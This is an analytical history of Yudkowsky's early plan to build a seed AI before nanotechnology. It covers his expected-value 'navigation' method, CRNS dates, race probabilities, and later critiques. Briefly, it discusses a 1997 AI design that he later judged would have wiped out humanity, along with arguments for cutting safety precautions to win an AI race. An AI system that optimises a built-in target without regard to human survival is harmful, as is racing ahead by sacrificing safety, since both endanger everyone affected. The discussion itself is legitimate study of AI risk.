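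The projection also depends on how long nanotechnology exists before superintelligence does. Dan Clemmensen, another member of the list, thought debates about politics and economics were a waste of time because neither would change much before the Singularity, even if it came as late as 2025. Yudkowsky (1997) disagreed in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, arguing that nanotechnology might exist for years before anyone created very fast minds, and that accelerating progress would leave governments and economies plenty of time to change drastically.

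If Clemmensen was right, there would be no time for a nanotechnology arms race, and Yudkowsky would have no race to win. Yet the catastrophe projection relies on part of the same assumption, since in it, technology transforms weapons while the world stays divided into rival armed states. Drexler built his strategy around the Soviet bloc, which collapsed within about five years of his book. Gubrud restated the danger with a longer list of possible rivals, but by then the great powers had few serious quarrels, and he complained that they were still failing to disarm.

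## Current Rate No Singularity, 1999 to 2000

In an appendix to *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky explained how he had settled on AI as the answer to nanotechnology. He used a way of comparing actions, which he called navigation, and a set of dates for future technologies, which he labelled CRNS, for "Current Rate No Singularity". Based on these, he argued that somebody should finish a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

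### Choosing between futures

Yudkowsky complained that television futurists concentrate on predicting a single future, either wonderful or terrible. Navigation meant choosing between many possible futures by changing how likely each one is. That makes sense only if people can affect the outcome, a point he stressed in a companion text, *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000). An older definition of "Singularitarian" covered anyone who promoted the idea that progress would bring a Singularity. He reserved the word for people who act to make one more likely, and he refused to treat the Singularity as destiny.

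The navigator starts with a goal and gives each possible future a value according to how well it serves that goal. The next step is to estimate how likely each future would be after each available action. Yudkowsky called the remaining arithmetic obvious. Reconstructed from his description, the value of an action *A* is:

V(A) = P(F₁ | A) × V(F₁) + P(F₂ | A) × V(F₂) + …

Here P(F | A) is the probability of future F if the navigator takes action A, and V(F) is the value of that future. The navigator takes the action with the highest total. In his example, "nanowar" means the large-scale military use of nanotechnology:

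| | Nanowar | Singularity | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Action 2 | 20% | 45% | 35% |

Suppose a Singularity is worth *S*, nanowar is worth −*W*, and anything else is worth zero. Action 1 is then worth 0.50*S* − 0.30*W*, and action 2 is worth 0.45*S* − 0.20*W*. By choosing action 2, the navigator gives up 0.05*S* but avoids losing 0.10*W*, so action 2 is better only if nanowar is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good. If the Singularity is worth 100 points and nanowar is worth −100, action 2 is worth 25 points and action 1 is worth 20.

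The convenient value of zero for everything else doesn't fit Yudkowsky's belief that civilisation must end in either superintelligence or extinction. If he was right and nanowar means extinction, the futures in the last column are still undecided. If a share *q* of them eventually reaches a Singularity and the rest end in extinction, action 1 leads to a Singularity with a probability of 50% + 20% × *q*, and action 2 with a probability of 45% + 35% × *q*. Action 2 is then better whenever *q* is above one third, however bad nanowar is. It mainly gives people more time, so its value depends on how they would use it.

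Yudkowsky said he had never done the arithmetic. He used the formula for the rules of thumb that follow from it, above all the rule that only shifts in probability matter. Any future that is equally likely under both actions cancels out when the navigator subtracts one total from the other. The starting probability still sets a limit, since nobody can take ten percentage points off a danger that has a 2% chance of happening.

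His rule for when to stop was that getting the relative quantities right to within an order of magnitude should be enough to produce clear advice. If the advice was weak or small changes in the model would alter it, navigation was "the wrong skill for making the decision".

His own example fails this test. If action 1 carried a 25% chance of nanowar instead of 30%, nanowar would have to be worse than the Singularity is good for action 2 to win. If action 2 had a 50% chance of Singularity instead of 45%, it would win no matter how mild nanowar was. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within five points. The numbers only illustrated the notation, but they show roughly how lopsided a real choice must be before the method can settle it.

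### "Don't meddle"

The appendix also lists rules. The first is not to "toast the planet", or lose permanently in any other way. Another is that before creating something, people must create the potential for it, which is why the plan starts with a programming language and a nonprofit organisation and only later gets to a mind. A navigator also has to accept every possible future emotionally and plan for any that has a reasonable chance. One entry concerns the variables that determine the future, and Yudkowsky's own argument relies on the dates when technologies will arrive and how easily people can change those dates.

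Another rule is to assume that in any large group, at least one person will do the thing you are worried about. If each of 100 laboratories independently has a 1% chance of building a weapon, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. With 300 laboratories, it is 95%. The rule explains much of his pessimism about holding nanotechnology back, but it also applies to AI. In a September 1999 message, Yudkowsky recorded Billy Brown's fear that AI would turn out to be easy and that "some misguided band of Asimov-law enthusiasts" would build it first. The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories must obey a few fixed laws, and Brown evidently didn't expect such laws to work.

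Yudkowsky took the rule "Don't meddle" from Dan Clemmensen, who thought the existing social system was good enough to reach the Singularity. Under the plan's "Clemmensen's Law", a modest change to the system will hardly affect the date of the Singularity, and a radical one will probably delay it because of the upheaval. In 1997 Yudkowsky had disagreed with Clemmensen about whether politics would change much before the Singularity. He now agreed that politics was a bad place to work, and warned navigators not to get drawn into political or social problems, however indignant they felt.

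This is sensible advice for a few dozen people on a mailing list. But following it also meant ruling out work for Mark Gubrud's arms treaties without considering whether a small group might achieve more that way than by speeding up AI.

The plan didn't follow the rule consistently either. It urged readers to resist any regulation of AI, evade it if it passed, and move the project to Australia or China if necessary. It also proposed to speed up AI for education while avoiding applications that would cause mass unemployment. Most people would also consider creating a new industry within ten years a radical change.

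### Dates that ignore one another

A Current Rate No Singularity (CRNS) date is when a technology would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and nobody intervened further. Yudkowsky was using the label by June 1999, when he explained it in a glossary at the end of a message. His estimate for nanotechnology began with Eric Drexler's prediction of 2015, which *Wired* magazine had quoted in 1995. He combined this with other experts' guesses, allowed for progress since then, and gave a 95% chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, and a midpoint of 2012. Reports of breakthroughs and large new investments then persuaded him that the midpoint might be 2010 or earlier.

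| Technology | CRNS date | Years after nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 | – |
| Adults whose brains have been altered for greater rationality | 2015 | 5 |
| AI | 2020 | 10 |
| Headbands that link a brain to a computer | 2020 | 10 |
| People with brains altered in childhood start to contribute | 2030 | 20 |
| Uploading, or copying a person's mind into a computer | 2040 | 30 |
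| Uploading for everyone | 2060 | 50 |

He projected each date as if none of the other technologies had arrived, because they would speed one another up. Nanotechnology would provide much faster computers, which would bring AI forward, and a superintelligent AI could presumably design nanotechnology. Any date that allowed for these effects would depend on which technology came first, and that was what he wanted to find out. The earliest date needs no correction, because nothing else on the list comes before it. The later dates are useful only for judging how far behind the other technologies are.

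The difference mattered in an argument with den Otter, another mailing list member, who wanted people to upload themselves before anyone built a superintelligent AI. In July 1999 he suggested that everyone working on an uploading project should upload at the same time, so that nobody got ahead. Yudkowsky, who then expected nanotechnology in 2015, replied that for everyone to upload together in 2060, den Otter would have to prevent a nanotechnological war for 45 years, stop Yudkowsky from writing an AI for 40, and stop individuals from uploading themselves for 20.

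That sum is invalid, and den Otter saw why. If nanotechnology arrived in 2015 and was as powerful as Yudkowsky believed, it would make uploading possible by about 2020. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)* (Yudkowsky, 1999), the reply was that CRNS dates leave nanotechnology out. For the world after it arrived there was a different clock, which he called NRNS:

| Development | Time after nanotechnology arrives |
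|---|---|
| Military "attack goo" | 3 months |
| Spaceships | 6 months |
| Active shields against grey goo | 1 year |
| Working lunar colony | 2 years |
| Uploading | 4 years |
| Uploading as an everyday service | About 6 years |

On this timeline, if nanotechnology arrived in 2015, uploading would follow in 2019, so den Otter was nearly right about the date. The wait until everyone could upload would be about 6 years instead of 45. Yudkowsky's case now rested on weapons coming first, three months before spaceships and nearly four years before uploading, and on his belief that no shield would ever stop military goo. He offered no calculation for these intervals, and the gap between weapons and spaceships is much smaller than any plausible margin of error.

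The 2040 date for uploading was also weakly supported. Yudkowsky had attributed it to a paper by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle. When den Otter looked the paper up, he found a proposal to map the structure of one brain for about a billion dollars with the technology of the next 10 to 20 years. Yudkowsky conceded that this wasn't uploading. He was sure he had read the 2040 estimate somewhere but couldn't find it, and the plan used it anyway. The error probably didn't affect his choice, since uploading would have missed a 2010 deadline even if it were 15 years closer than he thought.

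### From a ten-year gap to a target

In the plan, Yudkowsky used CRNS dates to spot deadlines. AI was ten years behind nanotechnology, and he wanted AI to arrive first. At the current pace, AI researchers in 2000 had 20 years of work left, so they would have to double their average pace to finish by 2010 and quadruple it to finish by 2005. Uploading had 40 years left, so its developers would have to work four times as fast to finish by 2010 and eight times as fast to finish by 2005.

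By that measure AI isn't the obvious choice, since the headbands had the same date and people altered for greater rationality were due five years earlier. The deciding factor was how easily a small group could speed up each technology. In September 1999, Bryan Moss told the list that AI was as far away as quantum computers on people's desks. Yudkowsky agreed, and dated both to 2020. But speeding up quantum computing took an expensive laboratory, while speeding up AI took only "a desktop computer, a compiler, and an excellent mind". Yudkowsky had pointed out a month earlier that altering people's brains would need a complete hospital as well as brain-imaging equipment.

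AI had other advantages for a small group. Volunteers could help, the first steps would bring results soonest, and hundreds or thousands of separate efforts could be combined. Yudkowsky therefore called it "the proper intervention point". He thought three part-time volunteers could start with no money, but a proper start would need about $100,000, with $300,000 available to keep the project going for at least three years.

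Yudkowsky planned for most of the acceleration to come from other people. A new nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would pay for the first version of an AI architecture and let anyone use and modify it. Companies would adopt it because it made software cheaper to write and debug, and computing already took up half of capital spending in the United States. Their programmers would improve it for their own purposes, and better versions would attract more users. Eventually the AI would help write its successors. Yudkowsky compared this with the World Wide Web, where small teams developed the core technology and people around the world supplied the content.

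The comparison is good evidence that free software can spread fast, but weaker evidence that AI could arrive ten years early, because that depends on what was holding AI back. Thousands of volunteers would help enormously if the obstacle was the amount of programming and testing, but they might make little difference if it was a shortage of ideas. Yudkowsky wrote that fundamental breakthroughs take genius or a lucky experiment. He assumed in his planning that the ideas he already had were enough, though he expected to laugh at them five years later.

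### The race in numbers

Yudkowsky didn't calculate how much difference an earlier AI would make. The following illustrative calculation treats the arrival dates of AI and nanotechnology as independent and normally distributed, with nanotechnology's median at 2010. His 95% range for nanotechnology implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 years and his 65% range about 4.3, so the calculation uses 4.5. It assumes a larger standard deviation of 8 years for AI, because nobody knew how to build a mind. The gap between the two dates then has a standard deviation of √(4.5² + 8²), or about 9.2 years.

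| Median date for AI | Chance that AI arrives before nanotechnology |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 14% |
| 2014 | 33% |
| 2010 | 50% |
| 2008 | 59% |
| 2005 | 71% |

Moving AI's median from 2020 to 2008 adds 45 percentage points to its chance of arriving first. The first year, from 2020 to 2019, adds about 2.5 points, and each year adds over 4 around the point where the two technologies have the same median. If uploading has the same spread as AI, moving its median from 2040 to 2039 adds only about a hundredth as much as the first year does for AI. That supports his decision to ignore uploading, although the exact ratio depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution.

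The conclusion holds under fairly large changes to the assumptions. If the standard deviation for AI is 15 years instead of 8, moving its median to 2008 raises its chance from 26% to 55%. If the two dates have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because faster computers help both, the chance rises from 7% to 61%. A navigator could therefore be confident that accelerating AI by twelve years would be very valuable, though the calculation gives no reason to believe that anyone could do it.

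Delaying nanotechnology to 2022 while AI stays at 2020 gives the same 59%. Yudkowsky doubted that he could delay nanotechnology, and he also thought attacking nanotechnologists would alienate everyone who might help him and invite retaliation against AI researchers. These are good objections to sabotage among transhumanists, but they hardly apply to a treaty between governments.

The target dates fit these figures, which give nanotechnology a 13% chance of arriving before 2005, 50% before 2010 and 99% before 2020. Yudkowsky (2000) announced the plan in *SITE*, with a target of 2010 if work started soon. An AI finished in 2010 would still have a 50% chance of arriving after nanotechnology, which is why he would have preferred 2005.

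### Whose intervention was missing

Yudkowsky's phrases for the baseline mix the three meanings of "without intervention", as well as adding one that isn't a baseline at all.

| Phrase | Use | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| "without further intervention, if progress continues at the current pace" | Definition of CRNS | Everyone carries on as now |
| "if I'm not running things" | AI in 2020 | Yudkowsky is absent and other researchers continue |
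| "current rate, no intervention" | The world's destruction | In words, everyone carries on as now; in practice, nobody responds effectively to the danger |
| "target date of 2005-2010 CRNS" | The plan's deadline for AI | The plan succeeds |

The last phrase contradicts his definition. By that definition, AI's CRNS date was 2020, and it would still be 2020 even if the plan led to AI in 2010. He presumably meant that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology's CRNS date.

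Yudkowsky wrote "If I'm not running things" in September 1999, when somebody on the list asked where the date of 2020 came from. He answered that AI researchers would take that long "to think their way out of a cardboard box" without him, and that he would like to have it done by 2005. Taken literally, the 15 years between these dates are his own counterfactual impact. Under the plan's definition, they would be the combined effect of everyone who joined the effort, and his share might be quite small.

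Yudkowsky's case for AI as the intervention point makes this worse. If a computer, a compiler and an excellent mind were all it took, somebody else might start a similar project, and his own would then add less. His answer was that such minds were rare and that almost nobody was trying. He counted only one earlier attempt to design a whole mind, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which had found new ideas in areas from games to chip design. Yudkowsky hoped to do for AI what Drexler had done for nanotechnology. If the problem was as neglected as he thought, he could have had a large effect, but the argument then depends on an estimate of his own talent.

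The projected catastrophe has another problem, which is that its parts rest on different assumptions. Nanotechnology arrives in 2010 at the current pace. Yudkowsky then expected many powerful organisations to develop its military uses as fast as possible, and to blackmail or attack one another. But governments that took it that seriously before 2010 would surely pay for it to arrive sooner, and if they didn't take it seriously, the arms race might be delayed. The projection also includes no protective responses, such as treaties and shields. He believed they would fail, citing Gubrud's paper for the Foresight Institute among others, but phrases like "no intervention" make it unclear whether he had predicted their failure or simply left them out.

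Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't find an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, what each stage would make possible, or how long the software would take. He struggled to imagine how governments would react, or even how he would, though he had been living with the prospect since he was eleven. Russell Ackoff's planners traced how an organisation would fail because that showed them what to change. Yudkowsky had projected an outcome and a date but had only a vague idea of what would happen before then, so the date was the main thing he could try to change.

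### Almost any Singularity would do

Yudkowsky wrote that the first rule of choosing the future is to make sure there is one. He therefore thought people should not be "picky, at all" about which kind of Singularity they got. He argued that even transhumanists who expected an uploaded human to be kinder than an AI shouldn't sabotage AI research, because the fighting would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely.

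In his debate with den Otter in August 1999, Yudkowsky said that his chance of beating nanotechnology was "dropping into the 30s", and he put den Otter's chance of success through uploading at 1%. As a rough example, suppose that sabotage would halve AI's chance from 30% to 15% and double uploading's to 2%. If extinction has a value of zero, sabotage is the better choice only if an uploading Singularity is worth more than 15 times as much as an AI one.

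But den Otter thought an AI would probably kill everyone. He asked whether anybody would enter a machine that killed its user 90% of the time and gave total bliss the other 10%. Yudkowsky replied that he had no better odds to offer. By his figures, a 30% chance of finishing first and a 10% chance of benevolence gave AI a 3% chance of a good outcome, against 1% for uploading. AI stays ahead as long as its chance of being benevolent is above about 3.3%, even if an uploaded human is certain to be kind. Yudkowsky's estimate of AI's chance of being benevolent varied from day to day between 10% and 70%, and he settled on 50%. This is what Yudkowsky meant in March 1999 when he urged den Otter to create an AI as fast as possible "almost regardless" of how likely it was to be hostile.

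The weak part of this argument is the 1%, which was Yudkowsky's own guess and which den Otter called too low. Den Otter also pointed out that AI researchers affect the odds, so Yudkowsky was demanding better odds while helping to make them worse. In effect, he accused Yudkowsky of treating AI's lead as part of the baseline when it was partly the result of Yudkowsky's own choice. Yudkowsky replied that uploading would not become the most likely path however many AI researchers switched to it. He was probably right, given a gap of 20 years.

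His plan gives a date for AI's arrival, but he had less to say about whether it would be benevolent and treated that largely as a matter of luck. The chance of a good outcome is the chance that AI comes first multiplied by the chance that it is benevolent. With 30% and 50%, that is 15%. Raising the first figure to 40% brings the total to 20%, and raising the second to 60% brings it to 18%. On these numbers, work on making AI benevolent could be nearly as valuable as work on making it arrive early, and more valuable if it was easier.

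One reason is that human survival was not Yudkowsky's ultimate goal at the time. He wanted whatever was objectively right, expected superintelligences to judge that better than people, and told den Otter that caring whether humanity survived was "not my job". He also gave little weight to the argument that delay would at least let people live longer. He estimated that humans had lived about five trillion years in total, so another decade for six billion people would add only about 1%. But ten years is a large part of the time those six billion people have left. The formula works with any values, so someone who used Yudkowsky's probabilities but cared mainly about people alive in 1999 might have reached den Otter's conclusions.

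Speeding up AI is also risky if AI becomes dangerous before it becomes superintelligent. Yudkowsky worried that any technology able to save the world might be able to destroy it two years earlier. He guessed that a self-improving AI would go from below human intelligence to far above it too quickly for anyone to use it as a weapon. If that took years, speeding up AI would also bring forward the automated armies that Gubrud feared.

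### If nanotechnology came first

Because a navigator had to plan for every reasonably likely future, Yudkowsky also asked what people could do if AI lost the race. The priority would be to keep some humans alive on space stations, away from the fighting, since any surviving civilisation would eventually build an AI. The stations would have to be ready before the weapons. On his second clock, spaceships came three months too late, so he wanted engineers to start designing the stations long before anyone could build them.

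Yudkowsky thought the most effective use of advance design would be for programmers to write a seed AI that was too demanding for existing computers, then run it as soon as nanotechnology made vastly faster ones. The AI would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities, much as the chess computer Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov by examining, by his figures, a billion times as many moves a second. The Singularity would then come almost as soon as nanocomputers, which he expected to be among the first products of nanotechnology.

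If this worked, AI could come after nanotechnology and still arrive in time. In the illustrative calculation, nanotechnology comes first 86% of the time if AI arrives at its 2020 date. Each ten-point increase in the chance that a prepared AI would start up before the weapons did would therefore add 8.6 points to the chance of a Singularity. If the main plan had already moved AI to 2008, the same increase would add only 4.1 points. The backup is therefore most valuable to someone who doubts that the main plan will work. It also takes little extra work, because both plans need the same kind of program.

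Yudkowsky also thought fear of nanotechnology might set off an ordinary nuclear war before anyone had built the new weapons. He didn't expect such a war to kill everyone, but he thought it would set civilisation back by 10 to 50 years, after which the survivors would face the same race again. The only way he could see to influence that second race was to preserve what people had learned about AI and computers. He proposed an "Australian Backup Initiative", since Australia had a fair chance of escaping the war, and a time capsule that could last a thousand years.

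## How the projection turned out, 2000 to 2026

Yudkowsky acted on his projection in July 2000, less than seven months after announcing the plan, by founding the Singularity Institute with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its first aim was to build a superintelligent AI in time to deal with nanotechnology.

### A smaller project and an earlier date

Yudkowsky soon added a note at the top of *The Plan to Singularity* declaring much of it obsolete. He had dropped open-source development and now thought the AI industry, which was supposed to do most of the work, might be unnecessary. The Institute planned to write the AI itself and began designing a programming language, Flare, for it.

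The expected date moved too. In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, a member of the mailing list, recalled that Yudkowsky's date for the Singularity had gone from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky replied that the range still ran to 2020, and gave four reasons for the change:

- He had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. Before that he had imagined the whole human race pooling its machines.
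- Brain cells fire only about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things in parallel that a fast chip could do one after another. This cut his estimate of the computing power needed by three or four orders of magnitude.
- Nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected, and so, to a lesser extent, had cognitive science and commercial AI.
- He had stopped asking how absurd it was to expect a state pension, and started asking when he had to do things if he wanted them done before the Singularity.

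The last reason supports planning for an early date in order to be ready in time, even if a later one is more likely, so it isn't evidence about when AI will arrive. The first reason depends on Yudkowsky's design, which nobody had tested. He had also wanted AI in 2008 before he gave any of these reasons. In October 1999 he had described a "hoped-for timeline" to the list, and in *>H: The next 100 months* the Institute's seed AI starts running on 8 January 2008. Fifteen months later, he gave the year he had hoped for as his estimate.

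In October 2001 Yudkowsky described the estimate as a curve that peaked between 2008 and 2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and 2020. It assumed that world events went on more or less as usual, without a nuclear war. He added that it applied to "a world with a Singularity Institute", so it included his own intervention, whereas the Current Rate No Singularity (CRNS) date of 2020 excluded further intervention. The two dates imply that he expected the Institute to bring AI forward by ten to twelve years.

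### How AI became the main danger

At the start of 2001 Yudkowsky still considered AI much less risky than nanotechnology, because he thought he knew how to build a friendly one and could see no way of developing nanotechnology that didn't end in a short war. But in a message that January, Yudkowsky no longer treated the AI's character as a matter of luck. He wrote humanity's chance of survival as a product:

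P(survival) = P(AI comes first) × P(Friendly AI is possible) × P(the first group to build AI makes it Friendly)

Speed improves only the first factor, and it could easily make the third one worse.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) was a book-length treatment of the third factor. "Friendly AI" meant an AI that acts to benefit people and not to harm them, however intelligent it becomes. Yudkowsky now classed AI as a threat to human survival, and cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among eleven possible causes of sudden extinction. He still wanted AI to be developed before nanotechnology, even if AI was the more dangerous of the two. He argued that success with Friendly AI would make nanotechnology safer, while success with nanotechnology would do little to make AI safer.

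He also warned against panicking and running from one danger into a worse one. Rather than accept a certain 20% risk of extinction, people might prefer a plan with a 5% chance of avoiding all risk and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk. The plan that sounds safer carries an overall 85.5% chance of extinction. The arithmetic is right, but it supports building AI only if building AI is the 20% option.

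Yudkowsky also took a second deadline from the book, one that didn't depend on nanotechnology. Cheaper computing makes AI easier to build, because researchers can make up for a lack of insight with brute force, but it doesn't supply the understanding needed to make an AI Friendly. So the longer the world waits, the less skill it will take to build an AI, and the less likely its builders will be to make it Friendly. With enough computing power, developers could use something like evolution to find minds instead of designing them, which would make Friendliness harder and give an advantage to anyone who skipped it. Yudkowsky thought humanity might survive ten leading projects of that kind, but not a hundred.

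This argument has held up better than the one about nanotechnology. Developers now train AI with enormous amounts of computing power, and they understand the results poorly. In 2001, though, Yudkowsky took the argument as another reason to hurry. He expected Friendliness to need less than a tenth of the programming effort of the rest of the AI, so he thought a careful project would hardly fall behind.

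In 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of essays about his early mistakes. According to *Raised in Technophilia*, he first noticed that humanity might die out in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about nanotechnology. When other enthusiasts claimed defence would be easy and talked of unbreakable diamond walls, he pointed out that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon. He then concluded that he had to rush AI to beat nanotechnology, which he had been planning to do anyway, "but now, with a different reason".

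Yudkowsky's later account creates a difficulty for the method. In the appendix to his plan, he presented AI as the result of a search through possible interventions. By his later account, he had chosen AI first, and the projection gave him a new justification for it. He warns in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he no longer remembers exactly what happened in which order. But his messages from the 1990s fit the later account, because he was looking forward to superintelligence in 1996 and worried about nanotechnology only afterwards.

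In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky explains why hostile AI hadn't worried him more. He had reasoned in 1997 that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth the same, so that possibility cancels out of the calculation. If life does have a meaning, a superintelligence will be better than people at finding it. He concluded that building one could not be a mistake. He used the same cancelling argument in navigation, where it is valid, but here it hid the assumption that any mind clever enough to work out what is right would feel bound to do it.

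He gave up that assumption slowly. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* he says that in 2001 he admitted a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then a 20% chance, and repaired his strategy each time instead of starting again. He still meant to start programming as soon as the Institute had enough money.

The break came after he published a paper on intelligence in 2002. While working on a science fiction story, he began to think of intelligence as one kind of "optimization process", meaning anything that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. The outcomes depend on the target that somebody builds in, and greater intelligence only makes the process better at hitting that target. He re-examined his 1997 design and decided that it would "definitely" have wiped out the human species. To the extent that the design was coherent, it would have turned everything within reach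 into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

| Period | Danger he saw | What he wanted to do |
|---|---|---|
| Until about 1997 | None to humanity as a whole | Build AI as fast as possible |
| 1998 to 2000 | Nanotechnology | Build AI as fast as possible |
| 2001 | Nanotechnology, and AI that isn't Friendly | Build Friendly AI as fast as possible |
| From about 2003 | AI that isn't Friendly | Work out how to make AI safe before building it |

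For most of this time the projection changed while the plan stayed nearly the same. The plan finally changed because Yudkowsky had changed his mind about what an AI would do once it existed, not because of a new projected date. As in Forrester's story about the companies and their inventories, AI was an important leverage point, but Yudkowsky had been pushing it the wrong way. If the 1997 design had worked, the Institute would have caused a catastrophe while trying to prevent one.

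In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described deciding to stop and admit that he wasn't ready. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments that making AI Friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI. He argued that a group that insisted on doing the safety work first would therefore lose the race and have little effect on the future. Vladimir Nesov replied that unless you know your plan leads to a good outcome, "there is no point in getting there faster".

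Nesov is right if every project is equally likely to end badly. Carl Shulman, a third commenter, allowed that cutting precautions to beat a more reckless rival can sometimes make sense, but warned that people apply this argument in a biased way. Suppose a careful group has a 20% chance of finishing first and a 60% chance of building a safe AI if it does, while its rival's AI has a 10% chance of being safe. The overall chance of a safe AI is 20%. If the careful group cuts corners, raising its chance of finishing first to 50% but lowering its own chance of safety to 40%, the overall chance rises to 25%. But if the rival's AI has a 30% chance of being safe, cutting corners lowers the overall chance from 36% to 35%. The decision depends on how reckless the rival is, which competitors judge poorly.

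### The dates against late 2026

| Technology | CRNS date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 | Nobody has built an assembler |
| Adults whose brains have been altered for greater rationality | 2015 | Has not happened |
| AI | 2020 | Ahead of people at much intellectual work, but not yet improving itself without them |
| Headbands that link a brain to a computer | 2020 | On sale, but they pick up only crude signals |
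| People with brains altered in childhood start to contribute | 2030 | Not due, but almost certainly missed |
| Uploading | 2040 | Not due, and nowhere near |
| Uploading for everyone | 2060 | Not due |

The nanotechnology date was the least accurate of these, and everything else depended on it. Yudkowsky's 95% range for it ended in 2020. In the illustrative calculation of the race, the chance that nanotechnology would still not exist at the end of 2026 was less than 1 in 10,000.

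Yudkowsky seems to have underestimated how much harder it is to design a machine out of molecules than to handle them. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he wrote that a mind able to solve the protein folding problem would have nanotechnology as soon as laboratories could make the DNA and proteins it ordered. AI programs now predict the shapes of proteins very well and help researchers design new ones, but no one has built an assembler. Billy Brown's 1998 objection that design would be the bottleneck has held up much better.

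How little has visibly happened is better evidence about the projection than our survival, because nobody would be left to judge the projection if nanotechnology had killed everyone. Mark Gubrud expected governments to start racing once an assembler looked about five years away, and no such race has begun.

Yudkowsky's date for the "first transhuman AIs", 2020, was a much better guess. No system came close to that in 2020. By late 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, though people were still needed to direct the research that improves it. An error of seven or eight years would be respectable for a guess made two decades ahead, and it would be within the 8-year standard deviation used in the illustrative calculation.

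Yudkowsky was less accurate about how AI would advance. He had chosen AI because he thought a small group could speed it up. As late as 2008, in a debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined progress coming from a small team in a basement with a few deep insights. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* points out that progress has instead depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. If so, a few brilliant volunteers could never have doubled the pace of the field, and AI was a much harder place to intervene than he had thought.

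Whether the dates for human enhancement are met depends on what counts as enhancement. Headbands that read brain waves were on sale well before 2020, but Yudkowsky listed them as a possible route to greater intelligence, and no headband increases intelligence. The 2030 date is still three years away, but doctors would have had to start altering children's brains at least a decade ago to meet it.

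In December 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that he would gladly give his ideas for human enhancement to anyone with at least $100 million a year to spend. He had specialised in AI because nobody was offering that much. The enhancement dates may therefore have slipped partly because so few people tried, but a projection at the "current rate" should already have accounted for that.

### The race with nanotechnology in 2060

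Yudkowsky based his choice on a projection that nanotechnology would arrive ten years before AI, but AI has come first. The table repeats the comparison with nanotechnology's median date moved, purely for illustration, from 2010 to 2060. It uses first the original spread for nanotechnology and then a more realistic one of 20 years. In both cases, the intervention moves AI's median date from 2020 to 2008.

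| Nanotechnology's median and standard deviation | AI first, no intervention | AI first, with intervention | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, 4.5 years | 14% | 59% | 45 points |
| 2060, 4.5 years | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | under 0.001 points |
| 2060, 20 years | 96.8% | 99.2% | 2.4 points |

Nearly all the leverage disappears. AI would have beaten nanotechnology without any help, so twelve years of acceleration buys almost nothing.

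Rushing AI makes it less safe whether nanotechnology arrives early or late. Yudkowsky's calculation from January 2001 can show how much safety he could have given up for speed. Suppose an unhurried AI has a 50% chance of being Friendly, the figure he had settled on in 1999. If nanotechnology is due in 2010, speeding up AI raises the chance of survival as long as the chance of Friendliness stays above 12%, so someone who trusted that date could give up most of the AI's safety. With nanotechnology due in 2060 and the wider spread, the chance of Friendliness has to stay above 48.8%, which leaves almost no safety to give up.

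His two mistakes therefore made each other worse. If his 1997 design was certain to kill everyone, building it would have reduced humanity's chance of survival to zero. On his original dates, that chance was only 7%, so the false date for nanotechnology made the world look nearly doomed and a reckless plan look reasonable. With nanotechnology in 2060, people would have lost a chance of about 48%.

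### Garfinkel's critique and the replies

In 2022, after Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel revisited these early predictions. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. Its clearest examples were the prediction that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and cause extinction by default, and the Institute's guess that its own AI would surpass people in about 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel thought that both, like Yudkowsky's view in 2022, were dramatic conclusions held with too much confidence. He acknowledged that he had picked unflattering examples, and thought there was about a 50% chance that he would end up wanting to correct something.

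One commenter compared this to digging up somebody's school essays, and was confident of being able to write a more damaging list about any other leading figure in the movement. Yudkowsky had been about twenty, and his website told readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. The Institute had also called its AI date "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding.

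Garfinkel had expected the point about age. He thought the old belief was still informative because it closely resembled the new one and because Yudkowsky had already thought about the subject a great deal. Another reader added that disavowing a prediction doesn't remove it from the record. Yudkowsky's youth in 1999 is a fair reason to trust his 2022 views more than his 1999 views, but it doesn't affect whether the 1999 projection was right. Choosing the examples selectively does weaken any conclusion about how well he predicts in general. It matters less for the projection itself, because he founded an organisation on these predictions.

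The participants also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had learned from getting the dates wrong. Garfinkel thought that Yudkowsky's writing about his early mistakes explained why he had been slow to fear AI but not why he had been wrong on timing. The 2008 essays largely support this. In *Raised in Technophilia* he counts noticing the danger of nanotechnology as progress, and blames himself only for failing to rethink everything else.

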